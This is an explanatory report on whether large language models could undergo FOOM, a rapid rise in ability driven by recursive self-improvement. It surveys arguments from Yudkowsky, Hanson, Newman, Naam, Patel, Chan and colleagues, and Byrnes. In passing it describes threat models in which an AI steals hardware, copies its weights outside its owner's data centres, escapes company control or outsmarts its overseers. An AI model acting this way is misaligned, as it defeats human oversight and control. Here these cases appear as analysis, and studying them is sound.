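# Whether a language model can FOOM: speed, weight size, running cost and self-updating as limits on recursive self-improvement

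## What FOOM means, and how a language model is trained and run

FOOM is a rise in an artificial intelligence's abilities that comes from the AI's own improvement of AI and happens too fast for people to react. The word is a sound effect, not an acronym. For most of its history the dispute about FOOM concerned machines that nobody had built, but it now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some writers hold that a language model is unsuited to FOOM because it is too slow, too big and too expensive to run, tends to forget old skills when it learns new ones, and is kept inside the companies that control it.

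### From Good to Yudkowsky

The argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

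A machine that can design a better machine will not necessarily set off an intelligence explosion, because the gains may shrink. If the first redesign adds 10 points of ability, the next 5 and the next 2.5, with each gain half the last, the total gain never exceeds 20 points. The philosopher David Chalmers later stated the argument's missing premise, that an increase in a system's intelligence has to yield an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

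The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky took up the idea in the 2000s under the name "seed AI", and in 2008 debated it with the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts. One of these, *Hard Takeoff* (2008), explains the mechanism using bonds. An investor who spends the interest receives the same sum every year, so the total received grows linearly, y = mt. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, the holdings grow in proportion to their size, dy/dt = my, which produces exponential growth, y = e^(mt). Human brains stay much the same however much science they produce, whereas an AI could use its discoveries to improve its own ability to make them. Yudkowsky expected such a loop either to "peter out" or to "go FOOM", because steady progress at a human pace would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

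A reader objected beneath the post that m can take any value. This is a good objection, because the equation makes growth exponential but doesn't set its speed. Something that grows 2 percent a year doubles in about 35 years, while something that grows 2 percent an hour doubles in about a day and a half.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) addresses speed more directly, using an example from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, each neutron causes, on average, k further neutrons. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1. The first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, had a k of 1.0006 and doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had reached the same k on their own, the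 reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. It would have grown 1,200 times as fast only because each round was shorter. The example separates two quantities that people tend to confuse: how much each round of improvement adds to the next, and how long a round lasts. Yudkowsky did not offer it as evidence about minds.

### Three terms that people mix up

Recursive self-improvement is AI improving AI, where each improvement makes the next one easier or faster to find. A model that corrects a mistake in its draft doesn't meet this definition, because it will start the next draft no better than before. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that nearly all of them study bounded improvement, in which a system gets better as measured by a fixed, external test. So "self-improving" in a paper's title is weak evidence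 that the improvement is recursive.

In an intelligence explosion, AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes recursive self-improvement as the mechanism that drives an intelligence explosion. Some papers, such as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* from the research group Forethought, use the term more broadly, to mean that AI compresses decades of progress across science and technology into years or months. In a software-driven intelligence explosion, the acceleration comes from better algorithms, data and code on a roughly fixed stock of chips.

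FOOM is narrower than an intelligence explosion in one respect. An intelligence explosion could spread across a whole industry, with thousands of AI systems and their human colleagues speeding up together, while Yudkowsky mostly had in mind a single system that gets far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* also lists possible causes of a sudden jump other than recursion, including an AI getting far more hardware or crossing a threshold like the one between chimpanzees and humans.

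### Days or months

Estimates of how long FOOM would take range from hours to months. In November 2008, Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's view as a single computer going "in a few days" from less than human intelligence to being able to take over the world. The essay *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, which attacks the idea, puts it at "only days or hours". *Foom & Doom 1*, by Byrnes, describes the classic scenario as a small team's system going from unimpressive to superintelligent in "days, weeks, maybe months", on very little computing power. According to Byrnes, most safety researchers now regard that scenario as somewhere between extraordinarily unlikely and already falsified, though he still finds it largely right.

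Yudkowsky's claim was broader than the version critics usually attack. In a December 2008 post, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky wrote that the core argument does not require a FOOM to take only a week and would still hold if it took two years. A 2-gigahertz processor performs about 10^15 sequential operations in a week, about 10^17 in two years and about 10^19 in a century. Yudkowsky reasoned that the range from a week to a century is narrow on this scale, and that there is no particular reason for an AI's growth to fall at the slow end of it.

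Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but has been done before. Two years, unlike a few days, would give people time to respond. The outcome would then depend on who noticed and whether they were able and willing to act, which is no longer a question of computer science.

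Many objections to FOOM apply only to the fast version. If training a new model takes three months, an AI that depends on training new models cannot transform itself in a week, but it could complete eight rounds of training in two years.

### What a language model is

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. The weights determine what the model does. The program takes in text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and uses the weights to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Running a trained model this way is called inference.

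Each token depends on the ones before it, so a single copy of the model has to write them in order. Serial speed is how fast one copy works through these steps. Extra chips let more copies run in parallel, but they speed up each copy much less. The chips also have to read weights from memory for every token, so their memory bandwidth, the number of bytes they can read per second, often limits speed more than their arithmetic does.

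A model's weights start as random numbers, and a training run adjusts them. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the actual next token, and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. Thousands of chips repeat this over trillions of tokens, for up to several months. Compute means the chips and the calculations they do. Developers have to divide it among training, experiments and inference.

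The model then goes through post-training, which is further training, much of it by reinforcement learning. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes the kind of reinforcement learning behind many recent gains in mathematics and coding. The model attempts a problem whose answer a program can check, and training makes text like the successful attempts more likely. This method suits code well, which is one reason AI has become useful for building AI. Salvaggio doubts that skill at tasks a machine can grade will carry over to the rest of research, such as recognising that an approach has failed and starting again.

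After post-training, the developer normally freezes the weights. If the model later solves a hard problem, its weights stay the same, and what it worked out survives only as text in the conversation or in saved notes. With continual learning, the model would go on learning in use while keeping what it knew. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a network trains on something new.

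Most models that do long tasks run as agents, meaning they act, look at the result and act again until the job is finished. The software that makes this possible is called the harness. It includes the standing instructions, tools, memory files and the code that determines when to stop.

Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, so this report uses an invented model with round numbers. It has 1 trillion weights of one byte each, or 1 terabyte in total. The weights are divided into many blocks, and a small switching mechanism picks a few blocks for each token, so each token uses only 50 billion weights, or 5 percent. Producing one token for one user therefore means reading 50 gigabytes. The choice of blocks changes from token to token, so the whole terabyte must stay quickly accessible.

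### Four ways for a model to improve AI

Yudkowsky deliberately left self-improvement loosely defined. An AI might improve itself by rewriting its own code, writing a successor, earning money to buy more server time or building a better chip factory. Chip factories take years to build, so a fast rise in capability would have to happen mostly on existing chips. That leaves a language model with four routes to self-improvement.

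The model could run more copies of itself, or faster ones, which would increase the amount of research labour without changing the model. *Hard Takeoff* describes an AI that would need fifty years to make the improvements it has in mind, and that then rents or steals much more hardware. If 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times as fast at improving itself, those improvements would take five years, and every later one would run on all the extra machines.

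A language model could also improve its harness, the software around it. An agent can edit its own instructions, tools and memory in minutes, without any training. Zhang and colleagues describe several systems that rewrite their own harness code, including the Darwin Gödel Machine. They also report that most self-improvement loops level off quickly, and that even the most sophisticated depend on tests that people designed.

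A model can improve itself more deeply by updating its own weights. It produces problems, answers or grades and then trains on them, either in a separate phase or while in use. The improvements last, as does any damage from training on poor grades.

Finally, the model could train a successor. Like human AI researchers, it would think of a better method, test it in small experiments and launch a new training run. The successor need not share any weights with the original model. As another reader commented on *Hard Takeoff*, there is nothing magic about "self". An AI that can write a better AI can do so whether or not it regards the result as itself. Training a successor also weakens the objection about forgetting, because a network that starts from random numbers has no earlier learning to lose.

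All four routes need a signal that distinguishes better from worse. Chen and colleagues find that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger when this signal is more reliable, with formal proof checkers the most reliable and a model's evaluation of its own work the least.

Slow output and running costs limit how much a model can gain from extra copies of itself. Gains from improving the surrounding software can level off early, updating the weights can make the model forget what it had learned, and training a successor is slow and expensive. The size of the weights and institutional control matter most if a model tries any of this outside its owner's data centres.

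As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of new code at Anthropic, its maker, though people still largely chose which research problems to work on.

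## The case that language models cannot FOOM

### A better design still needs a training run

If a language model works out a better design for language models, the design has no effect until somebody trains a model that uses it. A new design usually means training from scratch, which takes a long time and which people would notice. Sceptics were making this argument in 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, against the most extreme scenarios, in which an AI advances through many generations in less than 24 hours. The argument works against those scenarios because nobody can fit several full training runs into a day.

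The argument applies only where progress requires a new model, and its proponents concede that some progress may not. A model could improve its harness, an idea that Auto-GPT, an early agent built on GPT-4, had already made concrete. A model might also learn to edit its own weights, changing particular numbers to gain particular abilities. But it would have to understand what its weights do, which human researchers mostly don't, and finding out would probably still take many expensive experiments.

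Another reply is that slow training would delay the AI only once. An AI that is better than people at designing AI, and that can get the chips to train a successor, could choose a successor that is easier to improve. Such a design may exist, but nothing guarantees it. Evolution, for example, has never produced a quick way to raise a human being. The cautious sceptical claim is therefore that training limits the speed of self-improvement, perhaps to weeks rather than the minutes people once imagined. Such a limit rules out a FOOM that takes a day, but not the two-year version that Yudkowsky also defended.

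Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows mathematically that growth cannot be "singular" unless the generation time, the time for one trip around the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero. Singular growth is growth that would become infinite at some definite date. A fixed training time would rule this out, but not growth faster than exponential. For example, if every round took three months and the rounds multiplied some ability by 2, 3, 4 and 5, the ability would be 120 times greater after a year.

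### The ceiling of human text

A training run also needs data, and the 2023 essay *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* builds its case on this need. A language model learns to predict text that people wrote, so it learns to simulate those people. More capacity makes the simulation more accurate. A very large model could portray an average person more accurately than any novelist could, but that person would still be average.

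The essay imagines a model with far more capacity than it needs, enough to simulate someone with an IQ of 1,000. No IQ test goes that high, so the essay defines the score as roughly ten times the computation per token that it takes to simulate someone with an IQ of 100. After training on human text, this model would still never write like a person with an IQ of 1,000, because no such person has written anything. It would gain one superhuman skill, since it could learn to write in a single pass text as good as the encyclopedia articles and scientific papers that groups of people write slowly, with many revisions. This would be valuable and might help a FOOM to get started, but the improvement would level off at some point.

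Post-training could take the model somewhat further. The training text includes a little writing by people with IQs up to about 160, four standard deviations above the average, and developers could try to extend the pattern beyond the data. The essay's guess is that this might produce an IQ of 180 or 200, perhaps 220, and it allows 240 to be generous. It is easy to extrapolate how a cleverer mind would solve the same problems faster and with fewer mistakes. It is much harder to guess which problems it would solve that nobody below its level ever has, or how its new abilities would combine. It is harder still to guess what it could do after growing up in a society of equals, with teachers and books at its level.

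Beyond 240, the essay sees only one reasonable approach. The IQ-240 agents have to write a new training set, at least as big as the Internet, and developers have to train a new model on it. The cost comes from the Chinchilla scaling laws, which take their name from a 2022 DeepMind model. According to these, a developer who wants the best model for a given amount of compute should increase the training text in proportion to the number of weights. Suppose that a mind k times as smart needs k times as many weights. It then needs k times as much text, and the agents that write the text cost k times as much to run:

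cost of the new training set = k × k = k²

Going from 100 to 240 makes k 2.4, so the new Internet costs 5.76 times as much to create as the first. AI developers also got the first almost free, since they only had to collect and filter it.

The essay then supposes that computing power also grows k-fold between generations, so each generation takes k²/k = k times as long as the one before. With k = 2, four rounds last 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of time and leave the AI 16 times as smart after 15 units. A fifth round leaves it 32 times as smart after 31 units. Intelligence therefore grows roughly linearly with time, which does not count as a FOOM.

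The argument depends on a shaky assumption about computing power, as the essay acknowledges. Early on, smarter agents would improve hardware by far more than a factor of k per generation, so the k² increase in the computation needed would hardly matter. The slowdown begins only when chips approach the limits of what ordinary matter can compute, and even there the essay says the exponent was chosen because it gives an interesting result. But for a FOOM on existing chips, the same assumption is too generous. If the stock of chips stays fixed, each generation takes k² times as long as the last, unless better algorithms reduce the computation needed. So over the period that matters most, the argument depends on how quickly algorithms improve, which the essay doesn't estimate.

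Scaling computation in proportion to IQ is also questionable, because IQ ranks people against one another and has no true zero. Nothing in psychology implies that a score of 240 takes 2.4 times the computation of a score of 100. According to the essay, the real factor is probably higher. It could also be much lower, since a genius's brain is about the same size as anyone else's. But the calculation leaves out the physical experiments that some of the simulated scientists would have to do before writing about them.

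The conclusion rules out only that each generation will arrive faster than the last. It is compatible with huge numbers of cheap AI agents, each noticeably smarter than the smartest human who ever lived, and with very fast scientific and economic progress.

### What happens when a machine can check the answer

The claim that a model can only be as good as the people who wrote its training text is doubtful, because text records more than its writers' thoughts. A model that has to predict the results in a physics paper does better if it can model the experiment, and those results don't depend on how intelligent the writers are. A model could therefore come to know more about a subject than any of its sources. It might not use that knowledge when it writes in a human voice, but post-training can influence whether it does.

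The need for ever larger training sets is also questionable. People learn to speak and reason from far fewer words than a language model needs, which suggests that better learning methods exist. The essay argues that people also learn through their senses and inherit brains with many specialised parts, while a language model learns by a fixed procedure that does not improve as the model does. This is a fair description of a training run, but it is less convincing for a research programme, where a capable model could look for a better procedure.

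Speed might also be enough by itself. An AI that reasons no better than a good human researcher, but works ten to a hundred times faster, might do decades of theoretical work in a year. If that work led to a design that learns from less data, the calculation about second and third Internets would no longer apply. But research may be limited by experiments rather than by thinking.

The reply that has held up best is that models can be trained by reinforcement learning on answers that a machine can check, such as proofs and code. The model learns from its own successful attempts, so no human needs to have written anything as good. A postscript to *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* accepts this for mathematics and perhaps for coding. It suggests that AI mathematicians with an IQ of 1,000 might arrive long before AI scientists of the same level, because checking whether a scientific result is correct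 and worth having takes much longer.

This forecast looks good so far. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's observation that in 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, while by the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, describes the year as the start of a "massive explosion" of mathematical output. This progress did not require people to write a large body of superhuman mathematics first, so the claim that human data limits language models to human ability is false as a general claim.

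It may still hold in fields where checking is slow or a matter of taste. Patel (2026) remarks in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit Patel's videos. Narrow tools might transfer gains to other fields. For example, a system that is superhuman at formal proof could write worked explanations for a general model to train on, and the general model might then follow textbooks that it could not have worked through alone. The discussion of self-updating covers how far a model can improve by training on text that models wrote.

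FOOM depends on whether AI research is more like mathematics or more like video editing. Patel (2026) thinks it is like mathematics, and in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* expects AIs as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and superintelligence by 2030. The reason is that AI research has measures of success that a computer can calculate. One is the loss on held-out text, which measures how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training. Others include how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity.

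Cindy Wu objects that somebody has to define a measure before a model can improve on it. She thinks turning a vague goal into a score that a model can't cheat is most of the work of building general AI. Patel replies that advances in learning methods tend to spread well beyond the test that prompted them. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it also turned out to be good at generating text and images. Patel also reports a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, and the data had improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can do that work without experts in other fields.

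Patel's examples support the claim that an AI could do much of this research, but they are weaker evidence that the results would go far beyond human level. Loss on held-out human text measures how well a model predicts what people write, and a model could get better at that even if the ceiling argument is right. The open mathematics problems are better evidence, because no human knew the answers.

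### Newman: feedback can fade

A model with all the data it could use might still fail to take off if each improvement makes the next one harder to find. The software engineer Steve Newman makes this case in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* (2023), against a FOOM that takes "weeks or hours". He starts with the example of a factory that spends 10 million dollars a year making widgets. It then spends 5 million on research that makes production 3 percent more efficient. This saves 300,000 dollars a year, so the research takes over 16 years to pay for itself. The savings can fund more research, which creates a feedback loop, but each round saves too little to sustain the loop.

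Newman finds the same pattern elsewhere. Teachers train other teachers, and faster chips run the software that designs the next chips, yet neither has led to runaway improvement. Teaching is the weaker example because, as Yudkowsky points out, human brains stay much the same. Chip design is a closer parallel because better chips help to design better chips, but the cost of each further step has still risen.

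The essay also estimates how much automation would expand the AI research workforce. If AI takes over a fraction f of the tasks and the researchers move to the rest, the effect is like multiplying the staff by 1/(1 − f). Automating half the tasks doubles the workforce, and automating 90 percent makes it ten times as large. At 100 percent the formula is undefined, and the number of available chips sets the limit. Newman estimates that a leading company could run about 140,000 AI researchers around the clock, equivalent to perhaps a million people. That is roughly 100 times the 10,000 or so people who would have been doing the work before.

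A hundred times as many researchers would make less than a hundred times as much progress. The new researchers would not have enough chips to test all their ideas. They would be running out of human text to learn from just when they needed to surpass it, and earlier researchers would already have found the easy improvements. Newman can imagine progress doubling for several years, or keeping its present pace for a little longer. But Newman thinks capabilities could conceivably accelerate rapidly within months or years if AIs were clearly better than the best human researchers.

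A reader who worked at OpenAI replied that they expected human-level AI to speed up research about tenfold at first, and then by a hundred or a thousand times as its quality improved. The reader argued that fast enough labour can partly make up for scarce chips, and guessed that if OpenAI's researchers had AI versions of themselves that ran 100 times faster, they would get through their current plans about ten times as fast. The two agree that a hundredfold increase in labour gives far less than a hundredfold increase in progress, but disagree about whether it gives a factor of two or a factor of ten.

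*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily research labour can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Two versions of the model gave diverging results, so the historical data do not yet settle whether compute would be a bottleneck.

The best answer to Newman's point about ideas getting harder to find is Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. It compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has had to grow to keep the improvements coming. Software has probably improved faster. If that continued once AIs were doing the research, better software would supply research labour faster than the problems got harder, and progress would speed up. But researchers also had many more chips each year, which may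 explain some of the progress and weakens the comparison. Even so, while Newman established that the loop could fade, anyone who thinks it will fade now has to explain why the historical trend would change.

### Naam: the loop is too weak

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, offers such an explanation with more recent data in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If the feedback worked like the uranium pile described earlier, where k must reach 1 for the reaction to sustain itself, k would be between 0.1 and 0.2. Any improvement made by people would then lead to further improvements totaling only 11 to 25 percent of the original gain.

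*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) reports that OpenAI came to use 124 times as many tokens per researcher while running only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. That is about 7 percent more experiments for every doubling of tokens. This figure doesn't measure the quality of the experiments. If chips limited the number of experiments, researchers might sensibly have used the extra tokens to choose and design them better.

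In the same essay, Naam reviews experiments on whether using more agents could make up the difference. Adding agents mostly gets the work done sooner and does much less to help solve harder problems. Forecasters often use benchmarks, which are tests made up of self-contained problems, to extrapolate the length of task that AI can complete. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at an 80 percent success rate, one such extrapolation gives tasks 33 times as long as those that AI could complete in OpenAI's own research, and 41 times as long as those at Google.

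These gaps are good evidence that benchmark forecasts overstate what AI can do in a real laboratory, but weaker evidence about what happens when AI can do the whole job. Patel draws a comparison with mathematics, where AI was of little use to mathematicians until quite suddenly it was better than they were. A measurement taken shortly before would not have predicted this. Naam responds, correctly, that even fully autonomous AI researchers would face diminishing returns, but the size of those returns is disputed.

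In September 2026 Naam saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating, but this point has since weakened. In November the evaluation organisation METR reported that progress at Anthropic had accelerated, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Smith notes that the report relies on Anthropic's private data and its own measure of capability. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who doubt that an explosion is likely, also find an acceleration. They add that each unit of progress has become more expensive, which fits Naam's picture of a loop that needs ever more resources from outside. Such a loop can speed up progress and still be too weak to run away. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) similarly expects a year or more of rapid progress from AI coding assistants but no fast takeoff.

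Informed sceptics no longer treat an intelligence explosion as impossible. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, who doubts that one is near, gives about a 20 percent chance of an explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, puts the chance at more than 50 percent.

### Objections from the machinery

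Diminishing returns and scarce chips would trouble any AI that did its own research. Five other objections concern the way language models work and where they run:

- A single copy of a language model may think too slowly to get far ahead of the people watching it.
- The weights of a leading model are so large that few machines can hold them, which makes it hard for the model to copy itself elsewhere.
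- Running enough copies to transform AI research would cost a great deal of money.
- Catastrophic forgetting may prevent a model from simply updating itself again and again.
- Companies control the chips, the training runs and the weights, and they can refuse permission or switch the model off.

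## The case that they can, and the case that a different kind of AI will

Most of these objections are about a single model trying to improve itself, perhaps against its owner's wishes. Many people who expect an intelligence explosion instead imagine an AI company running a great many copies of its model to work on the next one. The company already has the chips, so it doesn't matter if the weights are too large to smuggle out. Institutional control won't slow the process either if the institution wants a better model as soon as possible.

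### A workforce of copies

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop. AI systems take over more research tasks and do them faster and better than people can, which has the same effect as hiring more and better researchers. The larger workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

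Better software can reduce the computation each copy of an AI needs, so the same chips can run more copies. It can also make each copy a better researcher. That improvement in quality is hard to convert into an equivalent number of extra workers, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

Newman objected that chips also help to design better chips, yet this has not caused runaway improvement. Chan and colleagues reply that AI could end up doing nearly all the work of producing its successor, whereas better chips only power the tools that engineers use. Improved software can also be used almost immediately, while a new chip design must first be manufactured. If expert-level models cost about as much to run as today's models, one leading company could run the equivalent of millions of researchers, compared with the thousands it employs. Once AI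 did all the research, efficiency gains at the current pace would by themselves multiply the AI workforce by 100 within months or years.

To show how much labour matters, Chan and colleagues ask what would happen if there were a tenth as many AI researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast. Progress would probably slow dramatically, because chips would sit idle. But this doesn't show that having ten times as many researchers would speed progress up as dramatically, because they would have to wait for chips.

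Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made an earlier version of the argument for Forethought in 2025. They assumed a fixed stock of chips, although a real company would keep buying more. They also assumed no sudden breakthrough, only ordinary software improvements that feed back into research. They saw two main obstacles. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and each new model could take months to train. Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for both experiments and training runs in the past, so they thought both might keep getting faster as the research advanced.

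### Four things that could slow the workforce down

One of the four frictions Chan and colleagues name is diminishing returns. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, it has taken more and more researchers to keep progress at the same rate. Extra researchers may also duplicate each other's work, or have to wait for results that can only come in a certain order. Historical data on AI suggest that a fully automated workforce would grow fast enough to overcome this, but the data are limited and the models are simple.

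Research also needs compute and data. Suppose an experiment is informative only if it uses at least 1 percent as much computation as the largest training run. A company with a fixed stock of chips can then run at most 100 such experiments with the computation needed for one full training run. A more efficient algorithm gets more out of each experiment, but it also gets more out of the full training run, so the experiments have to become more ambitious and the company can still run only 100. If AI research works like this, more efficient algorithms don't remove the bottleneck, and the limited evidence suggests that a software-driven intelligence explosion would be impossible. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and automated researchers might get better at it. Nobody yet knows which description is closer to the truth.

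The supply of internet text will probably grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. AI research can do without that text more easily than biology can, because a computer can check many of the results quickly.

Some tasks may also be hard to automate. By Newman's formula, automating 95 percent of the work multiplies the workforce by only 20, so the last few percent matter a lot. In theoretical work, Davidson and other economists find that an explosion is possible despite such bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough in both software and hardware. But there are no good data on which tasks will remain unautomated, or for how long.

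The last friction is that some processes take time, especially training runs, which can last three months or more. A company could keep improving an existing model through post-training instead of training a new one, but it is unclear how much improvement that can produce.

Only one of the four, diminishing returns, has a direct numerical estimate, and that estimate is uncertain. The paper therefore makes a good case that an intelligence explosion is possible, but a weaker case that it is likely. The explosion it describes would take months and happen at a company that has chosen to automate its research. Chan and colleagues think automation has not yet raised productivity enough to trigger one, though newer systems are probably getting close.

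### A researcher who thinks a hundred times faster

Another reply to the sceptics relies on speed rather than numbers. It appeared in 2023 in comments on two essays on the online forum LessWrong: *FOOM seems unlikely in the current LLM training paradigm*, which made the argument about slow training runs, and *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, which made the argument about human text. One commenter argued that a language model with human-level general intelligence, running on specialised chips that ordinary chip factories could make, could do theoretical research tens to hundreds of times faster than people. The model would also have read almost everything. It could do decades of AI theory and chip design in a year without a new training run, so slow training would not hold it back during that time.

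The commenter expected this work to make training much more efficient, perhaps enough to produce a superintelligence on existing chips. If not, faster research might lead to nanotechnology (machines that build things from individual molecules) and then to vastly more computing power. The commenter would call that a FOOM even if no AI had become smarter than a person. The step to nanotechnology is the weakest part of the argument, because building such machines requires physical experiments as well as theory.

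The speed argument is a good reply to complaints about what language models can't do, because if a fast model can find within months a design that human researchers would have taken decades to reach, those weaknesses matter only for those months. The forecasts in *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* assume that similar scaling laws will keep raising the cost of each smarter generation, whereas the commenters expect a new design not to follow them.

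The essay's author replied that neither the speed nor the number of copies can grow forever. More copies need more resources, and the speed of light limits how fast signals travel between atoms. The author also guessed that human technological progress would eventually become very slow if nobody ever became smarter, because many specialities already have only about ten experts in the world. But the essay already allows for very fast progress from cheap, superhuman agents, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The commenters are mostly talking about the first few years, and the author about whether progress would keep accelerating after that.

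A more serious problem is that researchers also have to wait for experiments. If they now spend half their time thinking and half waiting, then thinking 100 times faster would make the work go only about twice as fast, provided the experiments take as long as before. If they now spend 9 percent of their time waiting, the work would go about ten times as fast, which is what the OpenAI employee who replied to Newman expected. To do thirty years' work in one, they could now be spending only about 2 percent of their time waiting. That may be realistic for pure theory, but much of AI research is training models to see what works.

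Another reader thought that later acceleration was less important than it seemed, because people would lose control the first time an AI could outsmart those in charge of it, however fast it improved afterwards. On this view, the important question is how quickly AI passes through the range around human ability, since a slow passage might give people a warning.

### Byrnes: a different algorithm

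Steven Byrnes agrees with the sceptics about language models and mostly agrees with Yudkowsky about FOOM. In an essay from June 2025, he argued that language models will never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can carry out ambitious projects without human help, such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in annual revenue. When a reader objected that very few people could do this either, Byrnes replied that it was an example of something AI couldn't yet do, not a definition. Groups of people do this without help from other intelligent beings, so some algorithm must be capable of it. Byrnes thinks that language models use the wrong algorithm, and that their developers make up for this with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering.

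Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the outer part of the brain. It consists of about 100 million units with a broadly similar structure, and he regards it as a single learning algorithm that starts with almost no knowledge. The human genome contains only about 25,000 genes, which also have to specify the rest of the body, so the brain's basic design can't be very complicated. People with the same brain design that evolved on the African savannah later invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has discovered yet.

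He therefore guesses that a human-level AI of this kind could run on something like one gaming graphics chip, and might even be trained on one. Training would take about a thousandth of the computation that developers were using for language models in 2022. He also guesses that, once such an AI does anything impressive, only 0 to 30 person-years of research will separate it from superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models drive the takeoff, implies millions of person-years.

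Byrnes thinks the gap is so small because a brain-like AI would not learn by imitation. A language model becomes useful early because it copies what people write, but copying limits how capable it can become. Byrnes compares the brain-like AI to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human, but comparatively little to go far beyond it. Similarly, deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to copy invented one. Byrnes thinks that an AI able to work out human-level knowledge for itself would go on to surpass it.

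He expects the change from apparently irrelevant to superhuman to take at most two years, but it could happen within a week, during a single training run. Training from scratch might take only a couple of weeks, because developers could run the algorithm much faster than a brain and on many chips at once.

None of this requires recursive self-improvement. Human researchers could make the crucial discovery, and the AI might become good at AI research only when it was already superhuman at almost everything else. Byrnes thinks the AI's improvements to itself would then shorten an already short process. His scenario therefore becomes FOOM in the usual sense only near the end, and evidence about how well language models improve themselves is barely relevant to it. The development of such an AI would also be much harder to control. Tens of thousands of groups around the world might be able to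 train one, so watching a few giant data centres would not be enough.

### Would the new design arrive all at once?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that a new design would probably work badly before it worked well. He expected developers to combine early versions with language models, and to first get good results by using huge numbers of chips. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone would use a much larger cluster to train a system that could automate large parts of AI research.

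Greenblatt also doubts that a simple core is necessarily quick to discover. A 30-page guide could explain much of how a modern language model works, yet developing such models took many years of research. Go programs also spent years within the range of human skill. Greenblatt estimates from AlphaZero's results that strongly superhuman play takes about 30 to 300 times as much computation as skilled human play.

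Whether that is a lot depends on how much computation the new design needs when it first reaches human level. If it needs a single gaming chip, a developer can easily find 300 more. If it needs an entire data centre, multiplying the computation by 300 could take years. Byrnes's argument for a sudden change therefore depends heavily on his estimate of how much computation a brain-like AI needs, and that estimate rests largely on disputed views about what the brain computes.

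Greenblatt and Byrnes also disagree about imitation. Greenblatt thinks developers could train almost any kind of AI partly on human data, which would make it useful earlier and the transition more gradual. Byrnes thinks imitation would interfere with learning. He imagines giving a woman a brain module that makes her repeat whatever she has heard others say in the same situation. She would learn less by repeating something that makes no sense to her than by asking what it means, as she can now. Greenblatt replies that people do learn from one another's behaviour, and that developers would only need to find some way of using the data.

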